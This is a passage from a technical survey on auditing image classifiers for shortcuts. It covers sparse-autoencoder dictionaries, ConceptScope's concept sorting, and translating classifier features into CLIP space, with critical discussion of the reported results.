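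The other methods were no more consistent. Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 neurons of the classifier once using ADE20K and once using Pascal, and 60 received very different names. Neuron 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. They also trained concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. Most vectors detected their concept well, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1.

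They suspect the cause is that some objects appear more often in one dataset than in the other. Dogs are in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images, and "dog" was among the top concepts for "corn field" only with Pascal. They advise using images that resemble the classifier's training data. An auditor also has a reason to use other images, because the cue and the label occur together in the training data.

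Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that labelled concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. In their example, "bathroom" was explained by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. If a network cannot easily detect a bathtub, it probably doesn't identify bathrooms by first detecting bathtubs. They argue that a concept must be easy to learn to be a correct explanation, though being easy to learn is not enough. Their tests used concepts labelled by people, but the same check applies to a reference model's entries. If the audited classifier's activations do not predict an entry well, the auditor should be cautious about calling it a shortcut.

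### Concepts split across entries

Matching groups of entries works around splitting but does not prevent it. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to how SAEs are trained in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. The training loss adds up the error and the penalty one patch at a time, so shuffling the patches within every image would not change the loss for a given dictionary. The loss therefore does not favor one entry that covers a whole lawn over several entries that cover scattered pieces of it.

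Patches in real images are not independent. Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's neighbours predict its DINOv2 activations better than the same number of random patches from the same image. They used this finding to design an SAE that gives each patch two codes. The first is estimated from the neighbouring patches, and the loss penalises differences between one patch's first code and the next patch's. The second describes what the first leaves out, such as edges and small objects.

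They compared this spatial SAE with ordinary ones on DINOv2 activations from ADE20K, whose annotations mark the region each object or surface occupies. For each class, they took the entry that detected it best and divided its F1 by that of a linear classifier. With TopK, the spatial version raised this ratio from 57.5% to 65.4%. A measure of how much more alike the codes are within a region than across its boundary rose from 15.5 to 25.9. The entries' maps were also rated more readable, though by a language model rather than by people. The best single entry still falls well short of the linear classifier, so many classes may be split across several entries.

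The spatial SAE reconstructs activations less well than the ordinary SAE, and the gap in $R^2$ grows from 0.11 for patterns that vary slowly across the image to 0.37 for fine detail. Mencattini and colleagues accept this loss because they expect concepts to cover regions rather than isolated patches. That is reasonable for grass or ceilings, but some shortcuts are small, such as the source tag in PASCAL VOC and the metal token in the hospital X-rays. An auditor who uses a spatial SAE should check that it still detects cues like these.

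### Agreement between training runs

Fel and colleagues' stability scores compare the entries' vectors across training runs. An auditor also needs the amounts to agree, because they determine which images count as containing a concept. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained each dictionary three times, compared the vectors in much the same way as Fel and colleagues, and averaged the correlation of the paired entries' amounts.

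The tests covered 36 settings, combining four models (CLIP, DINOv2 and two small language models) with three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. Calculated from the reported improvements, the average scores for six types of SAE were about 0.71 for vectors and 0.57 for amounts.

The proposed alternative, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the non-negative amounts of the dictionary's vectors that minimize squared error plus a sparsity penalty, and then updates the dictionary. Its average score was 0.84 for the vectors and 0.78 for the amounts. Its gain over the strongest competitor was 1.9% for the vectors and 13.3% for the amounts.

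Experiments on artificial data show that an SAE's encoder can be inaccurate even when its dictionary is accurate. With 3,072 true directions, a TopK SAE found vectors with an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, but the amounts its encoder gave for them had a correlation of only 0.86 with the true amounts. Keeping the dictionary and solving for the amounts again raised this correlation to 0.95. An auditor who already has an SAE could do the same before sorting images. With 9,216 true directions, the SAE's dictionary was mostly wrong, and solving again made no difference.

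Agreement between runs can also be misleading. A version of ConSDL without a penalty on near-identical entries scored 0.85 for vectors on CLIP, compared with 0.78 for the full method at similar sparsity, but 5,564 of its 12,288 entries were duplicates. In the artificial data, agreement between runs correlated strongly with recovery of the true directions (0.90 for vectors), but Choi and colleagues note that this does not prove recovery.

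### Random baselines

If a dictionary of random directions gets the same score as a trained one, the score is not evidence that training found anything. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, rather than on vision models. They trained one baseline sparse autoencoder with its dictionary fixed at random values and another with its encoder fixed at random values. In a third, training could adjust the dictionary entries only slightly, keeping each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

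The table gives results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best entry predicts a concept such as sentiment. The editing score measures whether editing entries changes one fact in the model's answers without changing others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
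| Entries kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random dictionary | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Another language model named the entries and used the names to predict where each entry would be active. Its predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% accurate for the SAE whose entries stayed near their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures are not enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They suggest that with tens of thousands of entries, some will match a concept by chance.

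Their claim that the baselines "match" the fully trained SAE is somewhat too strong. Across both models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The measures detect the effect of training, but the margins are small enough that a good score means little without a baseline to compare it with.

For vision, the evidence comes from an entirely untrained baseline, which is easier to beat than a partly random one. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs for CLIP with an untrained SAE. The untrained SAE had clearly lower match scores, and its scores on edited images were near zero. Some established measures did not favour the trained SAEs, however. The similarity of an entry's top images was almost the same for both, and a measure that compares which images are neighbours before and after encoding was higher for the untrained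 SAE. Korznikov and colleagues also studied CLIP, but they only inspected example images from trained and random SAEs, and the difference was not always clear. An auditor should therefore test the dictionary against a partly random baseline before relying on its scores.

### Recognition by people

A dictionary is useful for auditing only if a person can tell what its entries represent. Asking people about thousands of entries is impractical, so *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts an automatic score used for language models to images. Each image is divided into a 4-by-4 grid, and a captioning model describes every square. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate an entry, then proposes a concept. It then predicts the entry's activations on ten other images, five that strongly activate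 it and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Across 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset, $R^2$ ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, but the interpretability score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. A TopK SAE for one vision transformer explained 95% of the variance on CUB and scored 0.02. For DINOv2, an SAE with a different encoder explained 98% on ImageNet images and scored 0.43. The interpretability score also did not correlate strongly with sparsity, with similarity among the entries, or with the measure based on similar top images.

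A low score can also arise because the captions lose visual detail or because a grid square cuts an object in half. Chiaburu and colleagues surveyed 16 people to compare the score with human judgement on two entries, "branches" and "water". On 14 images, human and automatic scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), which supports some agreement but leaves its strength very uncertain.

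People's attention also limits how many concepts an explanation can contain. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations of different lengths on 125 people recruited online. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when given 8 to look for, and 56.8% when given 32. Most wanted no more than 32, but recognition had already fallen well before that point, so 32 is better read as the most people will tolerate than as a number they handle well.

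The explanations also didn't help people much in predicting the classifier's answer. People were right 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 60.0% with example images, and individual results varied widely. An auditor whose dictionary has thousands of entries will have to show people a short list, so a shortcut can be missed because its entries rank too low.

### How split and unstable entries affect an audit

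Suppose an auditor has 1,000 test photographs of waterbirds, half of which show open water. The classifier is right on 95% of the photographs with water and 60% of the rest. If the dictionary has one entry for water, sorting the photographs by that entry reveals the 35-point gap in accuracy.

Now suppose the dictionary has ten entries for water, each active on a different 50 of the 500 water pictures. Sorting by any one entry compares 95% accuracy on its 50 pictures with about 77% on the other 950. The gap shrinks to 18 points because most of the water pictures are now in the comparison group.

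A ranking by influence is distorted more. If removing the water from all 500 pictures lowered accuracy on them to 60%, overall accuracy would drop by 17.5 points. Removing it only where one entry is active would lower it by 1.75 points. An entry for beaks with an effect of 3 points would then rank above all ten water entries, and the auditor might conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the bird. The match test would also work poorly for water, because each entry would have an F1 of 0.18 and the best group of three would reach only 0.46.

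Stable dictionaries can split concepts too. Choi and colleagues report that one broad "beer bottle" entry in an ordinary SAE for CLIP corresponds to five entries in their dictionary, for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. When they enlarged their dictionary, its "golden retriever" entry split into six, including separate entries for fur, tails and muzzles. This detail helps an auditor who wants to know which part of a cue matters, but it spreads the cue's influence over more entries.

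If an entry is unstable, so that a candidate shortcut appears in the dictionary from one training run but not the next, the auditor can't tell whether the first run produced it by accident or the second run missed a real concept. Using one fixed dictionary for every classifier at least keeps the comparison between classifiers fair. The last step of an audit, changing the cue in the images themselves, does not depend on the dictionary.

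Grouping related entries before ranking them helps with both problems. When Choi and colleagues clustered entries by the direction of their vectors, the centres of larger clusters matched more closely between runs than those of smaller ones. Grouping entries that are active on the same images is riskier. On Waterbirds, it would put the bird and the water in one group, so the auditor could no longer tell which one the classifier uses.

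## ConceptScope: sorting test images by a reference model's concepts

ConceptScope uses concepts from CLIP to describe a labelled dataset, and is the clearest case of a reference model used as a measuring instrument. How Choi and Lim build the dictionary of concepts, sort the concepts for each class and group the test images determines what an auditor can learn from it.

### The dictionary

The reference model is CLIP's ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer. Choi and Lim take activations from its 23rd and second-to-last layer, where each image has 257 vectors, one for each cell of a 16-by-16 grid and one for the whole image. They train a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty on the ImageNet training images, without using the class labels. They keep only 3,103 of the 32,768 dictionary entries.

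ConceptScope averages each entry's amounts over an image's 257 vectors to get one concept activation per image, and uses these activations to decide which entries to keep. It discards entries whose activation never exceeds 0.5 in the training images, because activations below that level did not reliably match a clear concept. It also discards entries whose average activation is above 0.1, because an entry that responds to nearly everything is hard to interpret.

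The first rule could remove entries for small cues. If a cue covers only two cells of the grid, its entry needs an amount of about 64 in each cell to bring the image's average to 0.5. An object's entry can pass if the object fills the frame in a single close-up, but a source tag in the corner of a photograph is small in every picture.

GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, named each remaining entry from its top five images, with the inactive regions masked. This cost about $7 in total. The sorting doesn't use the names, so a wrong name can mislead someone reading the results but doesn't change how the images are grouped.

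### Target, context and bias concepts

Choi and Lim sort the concepts separately for each class. Target concepts are those needed to recognise the class, such as a sea turtle's shell. All others are context concepts, such as a beach or a forest. A bias concept is a context concept that is unusually strong in the class, as the beach is for sea turtles.

To find the target concepts, they mask parts of the image and measure how well the result still fits the class name. Write $\mathrm{sim}(x, y)$ for the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for image $x$ and its vector for the name of class $y$. Let $x_{-c}$ be the image with the region of concept $c$ masked out, and $x_c$ the image with only that region left. Over a set $X_y$ of images from the class, necessity and sufficiency are

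$$N(c,y) = \frac{1}{|X_y|}\sum_{x \in X_y} \frac{\mathrm{sim}(x,y)}{\mathrm{sim}(x_{-c},y)}, \qquad S(c,y) = \frac{1}{|X_y|}\sum_{x \in X_y} \frac{\mathrm{sim}(x_c,y)}{\mathrm{sim}(x,y)} .$$

The alignment score $A(c,y)$ is the average of necessity and sufficiency. In the paper's example for the class "freight car", the original similarity is 0.25. Masking the region of the "freight train" concept lowers it to 0.20, and keeping only that region raises it to 0.27. Necessity is then 1.25, sufficiency 1.08 and alignment about 1.17. Masking the railway tracks or the graffiti hardly changes the similarity, and keeping only those regions lowers it, so both are context concepts.

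They compute these scores from 128 random training images per class, and only for the 20 strongest concepts. A concept is a target if

$$A(c,y) \ge \mu_y + \alpha\,\sigma_y ,$$

where $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$ are the mean and standard deviation of the alignment scores in that class. They choose $\alpha$ by how cleanly it splits the scores into two clusters. Averaged over six datasets, the best value was 0, although 1 was slightly better for ImageNet. A clean split is not necessarily a correct one, so this test supports the threshold only weakly.

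A concept's strength is its average activation over all images of a class. A context concept is a bias concept if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the mean strength of that class's context concepts.

This rule compares a concept with other concepts in the same class, but not with the same concept in other classes. If grass were equally strong in every bird class, the rule could mark it as a bias concept for all of them, even though grass could not help a classifier tell them apart. An auditor can check for this in the project's *Interactive Demo*, which lists the five classes in which a selected concept is strongest.

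A more serious worry is that the method relies on CLIP to determine what belongs to the meaning of the label. If CLIP associates seabirds with the sea, the method might count the sea as part of the bird. Choi and Lim tested this by cutting out 100 albatrosses and pasting them onto ocean and forest backgrounds. The average CLIP similarity to "albatross" was higher with ocean (0.281) than with forest (0.252). But in the ocean pictures, the "seabird" concept had an alignment score of 1.05 and "ocean" only 0.83, so the method still classed the ocean as context.

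The ConceptScope paper also repeated the sorting with two other CLIP models trained on different data. Agreement was high, with an average Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.875. But the albatross test covers only one class and one cue. All three models also learned from image-text pairs, so they could make the same mistake.

### Do the activations measure the concepts?

Choi and Lim tested the dictionary on six datasets with labelled attributes. For each attribute, they used training images to find the entry that predicted it best and the activation threshold that gave the highest F1, then applied both to the test images. For comparison, two vision-language models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT, wrote captions, and a language model judged whether each caption implied the attribute. The F1 scores were as follows.

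| Dataset and attribute | SAE entry | LLaVA-NeXT captions | BLIP-2 captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101, objects | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| DTD, textures | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Waterbirds, backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| CelebA, facial attributes | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| RAF-DB, emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Stanford40, actions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

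The SAE's average AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 0.76. It beat the captions mainly on recall. When captions mentioned an attribute, they were right about as often as the SAE, but they often left attributes out or used vaguer terms, such as "light-colored hair" for blond hair.

The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because labelled images were used to choose its entry and threshold but not to adjust the captions. An auditor looking for an unknown cue has no such labels and has to find the right entry by its name and top images. The scores varied little over four training runs, but each run needs its own search for the best entry, so this doesn't show that the entries themselves are stable.

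The alignment scores depend on masks, so Choi and Lim also checked whether an entry is active in the right part of the image. On 2,000 ADE20K images with 150 categories, the SAE's masks had an AUPRC of 0.399, compared with 0.302 for LLaVA-NeXT's attention maps and 0.098 for BLIP-2's. The masks worked well for large regions such as lakes but less well for small objects. Masking "beach" may therefore leave some sand or remove part of the turtle.

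A third test asked whether a higher activation means that more of the concept is present. The average Pearson correlation was 0.71 and the rank correlation 0.65. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the test compared activations with CLIP's own similarity between the image and the attribute's name, not with human judgement. The test also sorted the images into 100 groups by activation and correlated the group averages, which hides much of the variation between single images.

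### Known and new biases

To test whether the method recovers known biases, Choi and Lim retrieved the ten test images that most strongly activated each bias concept found in the training data. All of the retrieved images had the expected background on Waterbirds and the expected attribute on CelebA. On NICO++, where each of six classes has its own typical background, 73 to 74% of the images had the expected background. The best competing method, ViG-Bias, also scored 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA but only 60 to 67% on NICO++.

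The perfect score on Waterbirds means that the dictionary contains usable entries for the backgrounds. Sorting all the images could still produce errors, because the test covers only the ten clearest cases. The F1 of 0.78 on Waterbirds backgrounds is a better measure of how well the images can be sorted.

The competing methods train a classifier and look for patterns in its errors, so they can miss a bias if the test set has no images that go against it. ConceptScope avoids this problem by examining the training data directly. At this stage, it can therefore find spurious correlations in the data, but it can't show whether a classifier has learned to use them as shortcuts.

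Choi and Lim report that, in ImageNet, "necklace" is associated with mannequins, "bridegroom" with East Asian cultural settings, "balance beam" with gymnastics competitions and "Afghan hound" with dog shows. In SUN397, a scene dataset, "ice skating rink" is associated with New York City. The real-world datasets average 2.45 bias concepts per class.

Some of Choi and Lim's examples also show why a person should review the list. In Food101, a collection of food photographs, they give fried eggs as a bias concept for "bibimbap". A fried egg is a common ingredient of bibimbap, so a classifier that uses it may not be taking a shortcut, and CLIP similarity cannot determine whether the egg is part of the dish.

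### Accuracy across concept groups

To examine classifiers, Choi and Lim call a concept "high" in a test image if its activation exceeds the concept's average over the training images of that class. Target and bias concepts together then give four groups. For sea turtles, they might look like this:

1. High target, high bias: a turtle in full view on a beach.
2. High target, low bias: a turtle in full view under water.
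3. Low target, high bias: a beach with a distant turtle.
4. Low target, low bias: a distant turtle under water.

They tested 34 classifiers trained on ImageNet, including older convolutional networks and vision transformers. Accuracy tended to fall in the order of the list, both on the ImageNet validation images and on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings. Losing the target concept therefore lowers accuracy more than losing the bias concept. But at the same target level, accuracy is higher with the bias concept than without it, as expected if classifiers use these cues.

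Classifiers that did well on the typical images also tended to do well on the least typical ones. ConvNeXt-Large had the highest accuracy both on average and in the hardest group. Ranking classifiers by accuracy on unusual images therefore mostly ranks them by general quality. An auditor can learn more about a classifier's reliance on a particular cue from the accuracy gap between groups with equally strong target concepts.

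An earlier method, *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), indicates how large such gaps can be. Its reference model was a single ImageNet classifier trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to the pixels, chosen because the features of such a model are easier to interpret. People, rather than CLIP, decided which features were spurious for which class, and found 630 cases across 357 classes. For 89 models, accuracy was 10 to 30% lower on the ten validation images per class with the weakest spurious cues than on the ten with the strongest.

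The models also had their largest gaps in much the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn the same biases from the same data. That is plausible, but different models would also struggle with the same classes if images without the usual cue were harder to classify.

### An invented example

Suppose an auditor has 200 test photographs of waterbirds. The CLIP dictionary's "water" concept is strong in 150 of them and weak in the other 50. The audited classifier gets 96% of the first group right and 60% of the second, a gap of 36 points that its overall accuracy of 87% (174 of 200) does not show.

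To see whether the second group is just harder to classify, the auditor tests another classifier, built on the reference model's features, on the same images. This step is an addition to ConceptScope, and it gives the reference model a second role, as a counterpart to the audited classifier.

| Classifier | Strong water, 150 images | Weak water, 50 images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited classifier | 96% | 60% | 36 points |
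| Reference-based classifier | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

The difference between the gaps is

$$(96 - 60) - (95 - 90) = 31 \text{ points}.$$

If the same things make an image hard for both classifiers, general difficulty explains little of the 36 points. This assumption can fail when the reference-based classifier is much better overall. It might correctly classify small or half-hidden birds that the audited classifier gets wrong, and its gap would then be small despite a real difference in difficulty.

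Small groups of images also make the gap less certain. With 50 photographs in the smaller group, the 95% margin of error on the 36-point gap is about 14 points. If that group had only ten, the margin on the 60% figure alone would be about 30 points. Gaps for single classes are therefore much less reliable than averages over hundreds of classes.

Sorting errors usually make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that ten of the photographs in the strong-water group actually show land, and ten in the weak-water group show water. The audited classifier could then be right on 149 of the 150 water photographs and 25 of the 50 land photographs, and its measured accuracy in the two groups would still be 96% and 60%. The real gap would be about 49 points instead of the measured 36.

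A reference-based classifier may also use the cue itself. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that, on the Waterbirds dataset, CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land. For landbirds, it was right on 99.1% of those on land and 90.5% of those on water. Land backgrounds can't simply be harder, since CLIP classified landbirds more accurately on land than on water.

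A small gap in the reference-based classifier is useful evidence, but a large one could mean either hard images or a shared shortcut. If its gap in the example were 18 points instead of 5, the auditor would subtract 18 from 36 and might attribute half of the 36-point gap to difficult images, when both classifiers could be relying on water.

### Groups that differ in more than the cue

ConceptScope sorts existing photographs, so the groups may differ in ways the auditor did not choose. A waterbird on land may be further away, partly hidden by branches, or of another species.

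The difference can even reverse the gap. In 15.7% of the classes that Wang and colleagues studied, models did worse when the spurious cue was strong. For "car wheel", where the cue is the body of a car, accuracy was 54.2% lower on the images with the strongest cue. Those images often show a whole car, which belongs to another ImageNet class. In the five classes with the largest reversed gaps, 80% of the high-cue images contained several objects, against 8% of the low-cue images. The cue can pull the classifier towards another label, so a reversed gap doesn't prove that the cue is harmless.

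CounterAnimals, a benchmark for CLIP models, illustrates the problem with ordinary gaps. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal, some in their usual surroundings and some in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models do markedly worse on the photographs with unusual surroundings, which is commonly taken as a sign that the models rely on the background.

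Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute that reading. They grouped each image's patches into regions, blocked CLIP's attention to one region at a time, and recorded how much the image's similarity to the predicted class fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the influential regions lay mostly in the background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easier set and 46.6% of the harder one, but the share of errors attributed to the background was similar, at 6.23% and 7.26%. By these figures, background-driven errors explain only about one point of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Confusion between similar animals, such as jaguar and cheetah, was far more common, and the animals' poses also differed between the sets.

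This shows that an accuracy gap alone can't establish reliance on the background, but the count of background-driven errors probably understates that reliance. Suppose CLIP recognises a polar bear partly from the snow, and mistakes one on grass for another kind of bear. The regions that support the wrong answer are then on the bear's body, so the error isn't counted as background-driven, although snow would have prevented it.

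A second experiment by Agarwal and colleagues fits that suspicion. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place every object in 20 different backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing in some classes to more than 50 points in others. The editor may have altered the objects or left artefacts, so the background may not account for the whole drop. But each object appears in many settings, so differences in species or pose between the groups are a much less likely explanation than in CounterAnimals.

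## Translating a classifier's features into a reference model's space

ConceptScope compares the audited classifier's accuracy across groups of images without using the classifier's activations. An auditor with access to the activations can instead translate them into CLIP's space and describe them in words.

### Fitting the map

The method that Moayeri and colleagues call Text-To-Concept has four steps:

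1. Run a set of images $D$ through the classifier and CLIP, and record the classifier's features $f_s(x)$ and CLIP's image vector $f_t(x)$ for each image.
2. Find the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that bring the two closest together on average:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big\lVert W^\top f_s(x) + b - f_t(x) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

3. Put the name of a concept into several templates, such as "a bad photo of the …", pass each phrase through CLIP's text encoder, and average the results into one vector $t_c$.
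4. Score the concept in an image by the cosine similarity between $W^\top f_s(x) + b$ and $t_c$.

Fitting the map needs no labels, and once it is fitted, the auditor can test another concept with just another phrase. The map is affine (a matrix plus an offset). Moayeri and colleagues chose this form because a more flexible map could change the meaning of the features it translates. They fitted it on ImageNet's training images and found, in tests with one target model, that about a fifth of the images were enough.

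### Evidence that the map preserves meaning

For many pairs of models, the map explained more than 60% of the variance in the target model's features. A more direct test is zero-shot classification, which gives an image the label whose text vector is closest to the image's vector, without using labelled examples of the classes. Moayeri and colleagues applied this test to the translated features of networks trained only on ImageNet, without any text. On a task with 17 broad animal categories, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy. On a few tasks, the translated features did better than CLIP's features.

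Most networks did hardly better than chance at reading digits, which are of little use for recognising ImageNet's classes. Most beat CLIP at naming colours, but that test had only 11 images, each a patch of a single colour. On RIVAL-10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes with labelled attributes, translated features predicted colours least reliably and object parts most reliably.

They also translated the vectors that three classifiers' final layers use to recognise each class, and had a language model turn each vector into a single word. People judged the word relevant to the class's pictures in 92 to 95% of cases. This comes closer to what the classifier uses, but relevance is a loose criterion, since "water" would also be relevant to pictures of ships.

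These results show that a linear map can extract information about the concepts from the classifier's features, but not that the classifier relies on that information. Some of the success also comes from CLIP, because the map was trained on CLIP's vectors for a very large number of images.

### Con-spec: rules about concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, turned the translation into an auditing tool. Their specification language, Con-spec, has two basic statements, which users can combine with "and", "or" and "not". One states that the classifier predicts a certain class. The other, a strength predicate, states that one concept scores higher than another in an image. A user could write

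$$\text{predict}(\text{truck}) \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears},$$

which requires wheels to score higher than ears whenever the classifier's answer is "truck".

Mangal and colleagues tested the language on a ResNet-18, a small image network with 96.7% accuracy on RIVAL-10. They fitted the map on RIVAL-10's training images, and it explained 78.6% of the variance in CLIP's vectors on the test images. They called an attribute relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it, and paired relevant with irrelevant attributes to get 522 predicates. In the results they show for trucks and cars, most predicates held for a large share of test images, and the exceptions were predicates involving text.

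Checking test images doesn't rule out exceptions elsewhere, so they also tried to prove rules for whole regions of the feature space. Let $v$ be a feature vector, and let $\bar t_1$ and $\bar t_2$ be the text vectors for wheels and ears, scaled to length 1. Wheels score higher than ears exactly when

$$(W^\top v + b)\cdot(\bar t_1 - \bar t_2) > 0 .$$

This condition is linear in $v$, and so is the ResNet's final layer. A solver can therefore search a region for a vector that the final layer labels "truck" even though ears score at least as high as wheels. If no such vector exists, the rule holds throughout the region.

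The proofs succeeded only in small regions. In the trucks and cars experiments, the only regions where every rule held contained a single feature vector. Mangal and colleagues think many of the violations come from combinations of features that no real image would produce. A successful proof can also be uninformative. If wheels score higher than ears everywhere in a region, the rule holds there whatever the final layer does.

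Mangal and colleagues also looked for cases where the translation differed from CLIP's own vector. In one, the ResNet labelled a plane "ship". CLIP recognised the plane, but the translated features were closest to "ship". The researchers present this as a failure of alignment, but an auditor needs such differences, because a translation that always matched CLIP's vector would contain no trace of the classifier's mistakes. However, least squares penalises every difference from CLIP's vectors, including the ones the auditor is looking for.

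### Locating errors

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used the same ResNet, dataset and type of map to find where mistakes arise. They split the network into an encoder, which produces the features, and a head, the final layer that turns features into a label. They count an encoder error when CLIP classifies an image correctly but the translated features give the wrong label, and a head error when the translated features give the right label but the ResNet gives the wrong one.

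The ResNet misclassified 163 test images. CLIP was right on 145 of these, which Hu and colleagues divided into 61 encoder errors and 84 head errors. To check the method, they damaged parts of the network by randomising some weights:

| Damaged part | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Throughout the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block inside the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

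The method fails in the last row, where it attributed most of the errors to the head although the damage was in the encoder. This is probably because the map and CLIP's text vectors together act as a second head, trained to imitate CLIP from the ResNet's undamaged features. A "head error" then means only that this second head classifies the image correctly, which it could do even when the features have changed in ways that cause the original head to misclassify it.

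Hu and colleagues also compared how often each strength predicate held in correct and incorrect predictions. For trucks with encoder errors, the largest differences mostly involved wheels and text. A developer could use these differences to choose pictures to add to the training set. But there were only eight such trucks, so one picture changes a rate by 12.5 percentage points.

Their runtime detector compares a new image's predicates with stored patterns for correct and incorrect predictions. They report about 80% accuracy in detecting misclassifications. The detector caught 50 to 100% of the errors in each class, but the overall figure in the same table is 16.3%, which can't be an average of those rates. The class rates are also uncertain because the evaluation used only a quarter of the 163 errors, or about four per class. For the "equine" class, the detector also flagged 92% of the correct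 predictions.

An auditor also needs a person to decide which concepts belong in the rules. The list that Hu and colleagues use for ships includes "wet", so a classifier that recognises ships by the water would pass a rule requiring "wet" to score higher than "hairy", although the rule is supposed to check that the classifier relies on appropriate features.

### What the translation can lose or add

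The 78.6% figure measures how well the classifier's features predict CLIP's vectors, but an auditor needs to know how much of the information the classifier uses remains after translation. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features per image and the CLIP model used here has 512, so the map must send at least 1,536 independent directions to zero. Moving the features along any of those directions leaves the translation unchanged, even if it changes the classifier's answer.

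Least squares also discards any feature that varies independently of CLIP's vectors and of the classifier's other features, because the best weight for that feature is zero. For example, a classifier could rely on a faint scanner mark that the translation would omit.

Moayeri and colleagues provide some evidence that how the map is fitted determines which information it preserves. They fitted another version to classify ImageNet images correctly using CLIP's text vectors for the class names, rather than to match CLIP's image vectors. This version was about 5% more accurate than the original on tasks related to ImageNet and about 11% less accurate on unrelated ones.

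The translation may also mislabel a shortcut that CLIP does not register. If the shortcut appears with horses in the images used for fitting, and the classifier has no better feature for horses, least squares maps it to "horse". The auditor then sees what looks like a legitimate reason for the prediction.

The same thing can happen with cues that CLIP registers well. Suppose half the fitting images show waterbirds and half landbirds, with 95% of each on their usual background. Reduce CLIP's vector to two numbers, one for the bird (1 for a waterbird, 0 for a landbird) and one for the background (1 for water, 0 for land). One classifier has a single feature, for the bird, and another has a single feature, for the background. Least squares gives these translations:

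| Classifier | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|
| Registers only the bird | bird 1, water 0.95 | bird 1, water 0.95 |
| Registers only the background | bird 0.95, water 1 | bird 0.05, water 0 |

The two classifiers look almost the same on the typical picture. On the atypical one, the classifier that ignores the background appears to detect water that isn't there, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that it relies on the background.

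Fitting the map on images where each bird appears equally often on both backgrounds would fix this. The missing concept would then get 0.5 in every picture, which shows that the classifier has no information about it. A broad collection such as ImageNet is closer to this balance than a narrow one, although its ships are still mostly on water. RIVAL-10 has only ten classes, and the map's high score there may be largely because both models separate those classes well.

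Moayeri and colleagues suggest a different way to fit the map as future work, choosing it so that combining it with CLIP's text vectors for the class names reproduces the classifier's final layer. This would preserve the directions that matter to the classifier's decisions, but the auditor would still have to check what CLIP's words for those directions mean.

### TEXTER: selecting features before translation

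Even a good translation describes everything in the features, whether or not it affects the prediction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* gives the example of a cat for which Text-To-Concept returns "cushions". The paper's method, TEXTER, first estimates how much each feature contributes to the predicted class and selects the top six. It generates an image that strongly activates those six, passes this "concept image" through the classifier, and translates the resulting features with the usual affine map. It then picks the best-fitting phrases from a list of about 130 per class, written by a language model and a vision-language model.

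For vision transformers, TEXTER needs a sparse autoencoder to separate the features. Without one, a standard vision transformer gave the original label to only 11% of the concept images, compared with 99% when the autoencoder was used.

In the main evaluation, TEXTER's phrases fitted the concept images better than Text-To-Concept's did, but TEXTER had generated those images. Text-To-Concept scored higher when the comparison used the original photographs. A test that adds or removes the image regions matching each phrase is more informative, because it measures the effect on the class score. On this test, TEXTER did best for all five classifiers, and Text-To-Concept did about as well as phrases drawn at random from the same list. An auditor should therefore not read Text-To-Concept's output as the reasons for a prediction.

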